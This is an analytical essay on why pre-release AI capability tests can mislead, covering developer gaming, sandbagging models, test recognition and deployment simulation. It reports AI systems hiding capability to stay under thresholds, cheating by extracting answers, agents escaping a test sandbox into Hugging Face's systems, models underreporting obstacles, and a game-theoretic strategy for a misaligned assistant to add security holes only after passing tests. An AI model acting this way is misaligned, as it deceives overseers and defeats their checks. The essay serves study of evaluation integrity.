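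### When gaming pays

A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses has a reason to game a test when

gain × added chance of a pass > penalty × chance of detection.

Suppose a pass is worth 100 to the company, gaming the tests raises the chance of a pass by 50 percentage points, and the penalty for getting caught is 400. The expected gain from gaming is 50, so the penalty deters the company only if the chance of getting caught is above 12.5% (50/400).

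If the only penalty is a loss of reputation that the company values at 80, the chance of detection has to exceed 62.5% to deter it from gaming its tests. If the penalty is below 50, even certain detection won't deter the company.

Detection also has to mean more than finding out that a score was too low. Suppose outsiders have a 40% chance of discovering that a model is more capable than its developer reported, but can show that the developer did it deliberately in only a quarter of those cases. If the penalty depends on intent, the effective chance of detection is 10%, which is too low. (A gatekeeper could penalise every large underestimate, but then honest developers would pay for their mistakes too.)

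The added chance of passing depends on how close the model is to the threshold. The table compares full elicitation with elicitation that recovers 70%, using the same gain and penalty. The threshold is 50, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5.

| True capability | Average score with weak elicitation | Added chance of a pass | Chance of detection needed to deter |
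|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 55 | 38.5 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 70 | 49 | 0.58 | 14% |
| 90 | 63 | 0.005 | 0.1% |

A developer is most tempted to use weak elicitation when a model is just over the threshold, because a model at 40 would almost certainly pass anyway and one at 90 would fail even with weak elicitation. Gaming is also hardest to catch there. A model at 55 would score 50 if the test missed only 9% of its capability, and a shortfall that small looks like ordinary error.

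The calculation leaves out any harm that the released model does. A company whose model contributed to a disaster would probably suffer for it, even if no one found out that the company had gamed the test. That gives even a strategic developer some reason to want accurate results, though most of the harm would fall on other people.

Economists have started to study release rules in similar terms. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat companies' published safety policies as public commitments that base permission to deploy on reported capability. They assume that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one it lacks. In their example, the permission is a cap on what a system may do, and agents report truthfully only if the cap never tightens as reported capability rises. Otherwise, a more capable system can get a looser cap by looking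 weaker.

An evaluation gate reduces permission suddenly, when reported capability crosses a threshold. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the AI system chooses the score, but a developer that can choose to make little effort to draw out its model's capabilities is in much the same position. The gain in the calculation above is the value of the permission a developer loses by crossing the threshold, so the motive for gaming the test depends on what happens to a model that fails.

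### Companies' evaluation reports in 2025

If developers were gaming their tests, their published evaluation reports might show weak elicitation and reassuring conclusions that the scores don't support. Reports from 2025 contain examples of both.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model scored so high on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet meaningfully help novices create known biological threats but were close to it. It didn't explain how it drew that conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have changed it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to count as dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access.

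Google DeepMind and Anthropic left similar gaps. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently enough with the main obstacles to making a weapon. It based this on six multiple-choice tests and gave no comparison with human performance. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

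Outsiders can't easily say that a company gamed a threshold when they don't know where the threshold was. Readers could not check the conclusions of these reports, but that doesn't mean the conclusions were wrong, and a company can have good reasons to withhold details about biology. A company that wanted to hide dangerous capabilities would also have been unwise to publish scores that matched or beat those of experts.

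There is more specific evidence that weak elicitation can lower a developer's test scores. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score was about 41% of METR's, which was itself only a lower bound on the model's capability. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers used better elicitation to raise a model's success rate from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low score was not good evidence of that.

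Both gaps are larger than the one in the example where a model scores 49 instead of 70. Companies sometimes elicited far less capability than outsiders could, which would be enough to cause false passes near a threshold. But haste, cost and lack of skill would produce the same gaps as deliberate understatement. An outside group had already got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model, so a deliberate understatement by Anthropic would have been easy to expose.

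Google DeepMind corrected one of its own results in the less favourable direction. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt, but later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The difference shows how much a scoring choice can understate a model's ability. The correction is some evidence that Google DeepMind was not trying to hide that ability, since a developer that wanted a low score could have kept the original figure.

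By late 2026, at least some companies' reports included outside test results that disagreed with their own. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside group, found a mixture of improvements and regressions. OpenAI published all of these results in its own report. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would be sandbagging by the model, not by its developer. Different tests or better elicitation by Sequitur could also explain the disagreement. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risks, so the lower scores did not keep it below that level, though they could have helped keep it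 below Critical.

### Changing the threshold or the policy

A developer that makes its own release decisions can get around an unwelcome test result by changing the release rule instead of the test. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that the leading companies have largely defined the risk thresholds themselves, although many of them committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors". They also criticise the companies' frameworks for unclear methods and a lack of external accountability.

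A company's leaders may also make the final decision in individual cases. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. This shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before having to make any sacrifice to keep it. The change isn't evidence that Anthropic manipulated a test or had a particular failing model in mind.

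A company that cares about safety may still have a reason to drop a pledge to pause, because pausing alone may let a less careful rival get ahead. OpenAI has acknowledged this kind of disadvantage from its own pause in September, but a strategic developer could give the same reason.

A weaker policy also reduces the incentive to game the tests. If failing a test no longer leads to a pause, the developer gains less by passing and has less reason to distort the score. The scores may be less distorted as a result, but that is little help to anyone who was relying on the pause.

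The timing of OpenAI's framework rewrite looks more suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A company in that position could have raised the Critical threshold and declared Astra below it.

When OpenAI classified Astra on 1 September, it used the same two conditions that it had published on 7 August. A model counts as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, so the company's plans to rewrite the framework did not prevent the model from being classified as Critical.

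People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI later proposed industry-wide limits on superintelligent systems, which are meant to change as confidence in safety techniques improves. Changing them is sensible if the confidence comes from evidence, but a developer under pressure to release a model may become more confident than the evidence justifies, and the new limit would look the same in both cases.

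### The Astra decisions

Some companies have classified a model as dangerous, or possibly dangerous, when they had a commercial reason not to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, against theft of its weights and jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. Anthropic had established only that the model might be over the relevant threshold for biological weapons. Earlier that year, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues report that Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and that the company had sped up its work on mitigations.

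OpenAI went further with Astra. After a few days of evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it made its August announcement only a night later. A developer that wanted a pass could have said nothing and kept testing until it got a more convenient result.

In the evaluation that followed, OpenAI also had a chance to explain away a high score, but it tested the model further. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the score was inflated because Astra might have seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and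 used two previously unknown flaws.

Human experts then led tests against a well-defended browser and operating system, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI's published capability results come from a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the one most customers would get, so refusals were less likely to lower the results.

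All this is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can produce a result the company would rather not have, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives. In July, agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident, along with the early evidence on Astra, as a sign of growing risk. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny by August, so understating Astra's abilities would have been riskier than usual. A strategic developer might have made the same announcement because an understatement was more likely to be detected.

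The classification also didn't stop the release. OpenAI called Astra Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it on 3 September as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The label still had a real effect, since OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a result that stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than earlier models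 and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model after bad alignment results, but it is little evidence of how the company would treat a score just over a capability threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only about seven weeks after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, which included how it reported its work to users. The new model still had this problem. thezvi quotes OpenAI's report as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was easier to jailbreak in some ways, and changed which high-risk requests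 it refuses.

The developer may have kept trying until a model passed, or it could equally have fixed the most serious faults and openly reported the rest. The public results don't settle which, though a company that meant to hide the weaknesses would hardly have listed them in its own report.

OpenAI says it has since made its requirements stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a safety review that each model must complete before moving from research to internal use, and then to public release. OpenAI acknowledges that this slows releases. A week later, Axios reported that, according to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of the companies' unreleased models might never reach the public because they had become harder to control. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the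 Axios report, adds that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

### Will companies aim to tick the box?

Critics of company safety policies predicted early on that making releases depend on tests would fail. They argued that a company has a stronger incentive to pass its tests than to make its models safe, and that because the tests are imperfect, companies would end up with models that look safer than they are. The critics thought this could happen unintentionally, and worried that the policies might do harm if people mistook them for adequate protection.

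The common reply is that a company loses less by failing than this prediction assumes. Developers usually add safeguards to a model that crosses a threshold and then release it. Suppose an unrestricted release is worth 100 to the company, a release with safeguards is worth 80, and no release is worth 0. If failing prevents release, passing gains the company 100, and the chance of detection has to exceed 12.5% to deter gaming, as before. If failing only adds safeguards, passing gains it 20, and the chance has to exceed only 2.5%.

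Astra's history fits the reply, since OpenAI could declare the model Critical and still sell it two days later. But the safeguards also burdened customers. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI warned that the monitoring might interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws. Because these burdens fall on paying customers, a developer still has some motive to keep its test results under the threshold, especially for a model that is only just over it.

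Safeguards also move some of the pressure to a different test. Once a model has crossed the capability threshold, its release depends on whether the company judges the safeguards to be good enough, so the company wants the safeguard tests to go well. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts would get past the refusals more often, though OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and account monitoring. But OpenAI itself decides whether all the protections together reduce the risk enough, and a developer can test its safeguards as leniently as it can test capabilities.

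The reply works less well for stricter gates. Under OpenAI's proposed industry limits, a developer that couldn't prove its safeguards were adequate would have to stop at the threshold, while any rival that scored just below it could carry on. The gain from a low score would be much closer to 100 than to 20. A gate that can stop a company therefore needs a better chance of catching manipulation, or a much larger penalty for it, than a gate that only adds safeguards.

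## What if the model itself responds to being tested?

The model itself can cause an adversarial effect. An honest developer might choose good tasks, elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly and publish every result, and still get a misleading score because the model reacted to the test.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. People put that software in the cars on purpose, whereas an AI model might pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The comparison holds if the model behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, as the cars did, even if it isn't conscious and has no real desires.

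A model may recognise a test and behave differently without any plan to affect the result. It may underperform to influence the release decision. Or it may cheat to get a high score, which on a dangerous-capability test makes it look more dangerous.

| What the model does | Effect on its danger score | Likely mistake at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test and behaves differently, without a plan | Up or down | Either |
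| Underperforms to influence the decision | Down | False pass |
| Cheats, and the testers count this as success | Up | False alarm |
| Cheats, and the testers count this as failure | Down, if it could have done the task honestly | False pass |

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model passes if it scores below 50. A model that can answer 70 of them but deliberately gets 21 of those wrong scores 49 and passes. If another model can answer only 40 but finds the answers to 20 more in a file it wasn't supposed to open, it scores 60 and fails.

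### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, but a system can come to behave differently in tests without any reasoning at all. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to avoid ones that replicated quickly by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes. Something similar could happen to a language model if its developer mostly rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

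Anthropic and two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at noticing tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests and seemed to behave better in them, which made it look safer. Noticing a dangerous-capability test could lower or raise a model's score. The model might refuse more often when a question looks like a check on its knowledge of weapons, or work more carefully when it looks like an exam.

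Models can tell most tests from real use when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six kinds of test. They then showed the complete exchanges, along with real ChatGPT conversations, to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or ordinary use. They also counted how often the model discussed, in its written reasoning, how people were overseeing it.

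| Source of the exchange | Labelled as a test | Reasoning discussed oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 17% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

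The copies mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Keeping a test private made little difference, since a model can still recognise the format of a test it has never seen.

The high percentages measure what a model can work out when asked, which may be more than it notices while doing a task. In the last four rows, all capability tests, oversight came up in the reasoning much less often than in the tests of behaviour. But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

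A model's written remarks about being tested are also a poor measure of how awareness changes between models. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests.

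Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that it measures this imperfectly (Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It is trying to make its tests more realistic by building them from real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep some safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as ones based on monitoring models after deployment.

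### Underperforming to influence the decision

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can arrange it, but a model might also do it on its own. Kumari explains that, according to Anthropic's report, a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Models can underperform on tests of dangerous skills while performing normally on other tasks.

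Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example from Claude 3.7. The model was answering biology questions and had access to documentation stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. It worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay below a 50% threshold. It reconsidered because the situation looked like a test of whether it would give wrong answers to avoid a consequence, and it submitted the correct ones.

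This is a single transcript from a constructed situation, so it does not show how often models would do this unprompted. The model answered honestly in the end, but because it suspected a test of honesty. That gives little reassurance about what it would do without that suspicion.

A deliberately low score looks the same as one caused by weak elicitation, and repeating the test wouldn't expose it, because the model could underperform every time.

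Testers can search a model's output for signs of sandbagging. *Sandbagging*, from the same unofficial notes, describes how Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 of Mythos Preview's test transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. The 597 biology transcripts came from a version of Mythos Preview trained only to be helpful, because refusals would otherwise have lowered its performance. Such a search could catch reasoning like Claude 3.7's, but is much less likely to catch a model that makes a plausible mistake without giving a reason.

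Kovařík and colleagues point out that when a model can recognise tests and its goals concern only what happens after deployment, tests can establish a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound. A model that solves a task can do it, but when a model fails, the testers don't know whether it could have succeeded. This is a problem for an evaluation gate, because letting a model pass means claiming an upper bound on its capability.

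### Cheating to score well

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

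METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which put the 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far above what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

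Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the testers discard the tasks it cheated on. The model's real ability could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, since nobody knows how many of those tasks it could have solved honestly. If a model must score below 50% to pass, this one passes only when cheating counts as failure.

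Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a test measures whether a model does useful work. In a dangerous-capability test, it makes the model look safer, possibly much safer if the model cheats on hard tasks it could have solved. Counting cheating as success errs towards overstating the danger.

METR had to rely instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. These led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

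METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous, particularly if a developer had used the same detection methods to decide when its training had worked.

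A much more serious failure led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model without their usual safeguards. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test.

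The roughly 700 agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to get those answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given tasks with no solution. The investigators acknowledged that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

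OpenAI had nothing to gain from an inflated score, which would have made its models look more dangerous, so this is a good example of an adversarial effect that doesn't depend on a strategic developer. It also shows that cheating does not always lead to a false alarm. A score the agents got by tampering with the scorer would have been wrong, but breaking into a real company's systems is itself strong evidence of dangerous cyber capability. If testers only recorded the tasks as failures, they would lose the evaluation's most important result.

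### The test-or-deployment game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out when tests remain informative about a strategic model. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no misbehaviour, uses it 10,000 times. On each input, the assistant either writes secure code or deliberately adds a security hole. The company initially thinks there is an even chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to add holes once deployed.

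A strategic, misaligned assistant that recognises every test can behave perfectly until deployment and misbehave afterwards, so a clean result gives the company no evidence that the assistant is aligned. A simple argument for safety instead assumes that a misaligned assistant adds holes at a fixed rate, say 1% of the time. Under that assumption, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without adding one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result would be very good evidence of alignment.

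Now suppose the assistant cannot tell tests from deployment and cannot remember having been tested. It has to choose one probability, p, of adding a hole on any input. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u] × 10,000,

where N is the number of tests. The first factor is the chance of passing them all. The assistant values each hole that it adds in deployment at 1 and each honest answer there at u, and gets nothing if the company doesn't deploy it. The best choice is

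p = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)].

If u is zero, the formula gives a probability of 1 in 1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and adds about ten holes if it does. With 10,000 tests, its chance of passing would still be 37%, but it would add only about one hole. More tests limit the damage, even though they don't make the assistant more likely to fail. If u is above about 0.001, meaning the assistant gets even a little value from honest work, the formula gives a probability below zero. The assistant then does best by never adding a hole, because doing so would risk its deployment.

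This result assumes that the assistant can't recognise the tests. Suppose instead that it can recognise some of them, and that nothing in deployment shows the assistant that it has been deployed. It behaves well in every test it recognises, so only the tests it doesn't recognise restrain it. With u at zero, the same calculation gives these results.

| Average number of the 1,000 tests it cannot recognise | Chance that it passes | Holes in 10,000 uses if it passes |
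|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 100 |
| 10 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 |

By this reasoning, adding 900 obvious tests to 100 realistic ones adds no value. A few realistic tests are still much better than none.

Signs that appear only in deployment cause a different problem. Suppose 1% of real inputs contain something that could not occur in a test. The assistant can then misbehave only on those inputs, so it passes every test and still adds about 100 holes, however many tests the company runs. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this kind of strategy and conclude that adding tests sometimes makes no difference.

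A test designer therefore has to deal with two kinds of cue. Exam-style wording reveals that the model is being tested, but the designer can rewrite it. Live websites, real customers and long working histories may reveal that the model is deployed, and these are harder to reproduce safely in a test. Kovařík and colleagues also mention restricting deployment so that the model only receives inputs like those in the tests. None of these measures helps with harm that the testers cannot detect, since a model could cause it during the tests and still pass.

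The coding example is about behaviour, but similar reasoning applies to a capability that a model is hiding. If the model cannot tell a test from real use, it has to underperform in both. The model that knows 70 answers and scores 49 would then be only as useful to ordinary users as one that knows 49, so its score would accurately describe what they get. But someone who fine-tuned the model, or found a prompt that stopped it from holding back, could still get the hidden capability.

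Kovařík and colleagues present their game-theoretic models as simplified illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. Real AI systems may not pursue consistent goals, and a real evaluator would not necessarily reject a system after one failure. The game is most useful for identifying the assumptions behind a safety argument. Concluding that a system is safe because it passed many tests means assuming that it cannot tell when it is being tested.

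### Simulating deployment

OpenAI has developed a method called Deployment Simulation that makes tests much harder for a model to recognise. Researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rate of misbehaviour in the simulation as their forecast of the rate after release.

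Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

They compared the forecasts with "Challenging Prompts", a standard OpenAI test of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new model's release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Difficult prompts are good for finding out whether a model can misbehave, but they appear to be a poor guide to whether users will see more misbehaviour.

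The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect they can reduce.

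Tests of dangerous capabilities often require a model to use tools for hours, which is harder to simulate than a chat. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code from the time.

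Even a perfect simulation of ordinary use would not reveal a hidden dangerous capability, because it measures what a model does in response to ordinary requests, and very few users ask for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments were limited to behaviour that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. If one conversation in ten million would lead to a disaster, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one.

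A larger sample would not entirely solve this. The conversations come from people who were using an earlier model, and they had no reason to ask for things it couldn't do. If the new model can plan a cyberattack that its predecessor could not, the old conversations may contain no request that would reveal this ability. And if the new model underperforms on dangerous questions in every setting, an accurate simulation will reproduce the underperformance. OpenAI therefore recommends using the method alongside adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

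### Users as adversaries

After release, users also look for what the tests missed, and they don't need to know about the tests to do so. Most only want to get more out of the model, but some want help that its developer meant to withhold. They try things, keep what works and often share it, so the requests that spread are disproportionately ones where the model does more than the test indicated.

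Users also make far more attempts than testers can. Suppose a way around a model's safeguards works once in a million attempts. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it, while users who make 100 million will almost certainly find it. Once someone publishes it, the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies to anyone who copies it.

Because users search so widely, their failure to find a problem is also evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of capability. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but considered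 the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate. METR based its agreement partly on its own testing and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

That evidence arrives only after the gatekeeper has decided to release the model. It also reveals some capabilities better than others. A user who automated a field of research would probably tell people about it, but one who got useful help with a weapon would have strong reason to keep quiet.

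## Which of the four effects reach an honest developer?

All four can. Regressional, extremal and causal effects need no dishonesty, and an adversarial effect can come from the model instead of the developer.

The table below also includes a well-meaning developer under pressure, which falls between the honest and the strategic developer. It wants to know how dangerous its model is, but it also has a launch date, rivals and paying customers, so it tends to settle doubtful points in favour of release.

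| Effect | Honest developer | Well-meaning developer under pressure | Strategic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes. Chance errors favour some models. Modest for a single test. | Yes. It retests mainly after fails. Larger, and grows with each retest. | Yes. It retests until it gets a pass. Large enough to pass most models near the threshold. |
| Extremal | Yes. New models differ from those that testers validated the test on. No known limit. | Yes. It also has less time to validate the test again. No known limit. | Yes. It can look for cases where the test is weak. No known limit. |
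| Causal | Yes, if it changes a model in response to a result. Up to the whole fall in the score. | Yes. The quickest fixes are often the narrowest. Up to the whole fall in the score. | Yes. It chooses cosmetic fixes on purpose. Up to the whole fall in the score. |
| Adversarial | Only through others, such as the model. Up to everything the model can hide. | Yes, through others and through staff with goals of their own. As large as the leeway in the rules. | Yes. The developer is the adversary. Limited mainly by the risk of detection. |

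### Why the effects differ in size

In the worked example with a noisy test, the true danger of the models that passed was on average about 9 points higher than their scores, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

Pressure makes chance errors more likely to favor passing the model. Suppose a model passes if it scores below 50, its true capability is 55, and the test error has a standard deviation of 10. An honest developer that tests the model once will pass it 31% of the time. A developer under pressure that retests after a narrow fail, between 50 and 60, and goes by the second result will pass it 43% of the time. A strategic developer that tests up to five times and accepts any pass will pass it 84% of the time.

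Retesting narrow fails is easy to defend because it also helps safe models pass. A model with a true capability of 45 would pass 86% of the time instead of 69%. But a developer that cared only about accuracy would retest narrow passes as well. If it retested every score between 40 and 60, the model at 55 would pass 26% of the time and the model at 45 would pass 74% of the time, so both kinds of mistake would be rarer than with no retesting.

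Extremal effects have no known limit, because the data from validating a test don't show how wrong it will be for a new kind of model. An honest developer can validate the test again, but that takes time. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial of novices for eight weeks, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1. A company working at that speed would find it hard to run such a trial for every model. A strategic developer might skip this validation, or submit its model in a form that the test measures poorly.

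With causal effects, as much as the whole improvement can be false. In the earlier example of refusal training, the test score fell by 60 points but the held-out score fell by only 8. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal effects to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to "simple lack of foresight", and an honest developer can have either problem. A developer under pressure is likely to stop at the first fix that produces a pass. A strategic developer may run the same training, knowing that it is cosmetic.

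The adversarial effects reach an honest developer from sources other than its own decisions, mainly a model that underperforms or cheats on the tests. If a model hid everything it knew, the developer could learn nothing about the model's capability from the score, however hard it tried to be accurate.

### Who counts as the regulator?

Whether an effect is causal or adversarial depends on who set the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a failed model to refuse questions in the test's wording, and the model then passes. The effect is causal if the developer set the threshold for its own use, because the developer is then the regulator. It is adversarial if a government set the threshold and the developer wants to sell the model, because the developer is then an agent.

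Manheim and Garrabrant make this point in a footnote to their example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades. They count this as causal only if the teacher is the regulator rather than an agent. The causal and adversarial categories also overlap in their formal account, where they describe the normal cobra effect, which is adversarial, as a form of causal effect that works by metric manipulation.

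If a company's board sets the threshold and a product team trains the model to pass, the company as a whole has caused the effect itself. From the board's point of view, however, the team is a separate agent trying to meet a launch date. Regulators and customers, who had no part in the training, may also rely on the results if the company publishes them.

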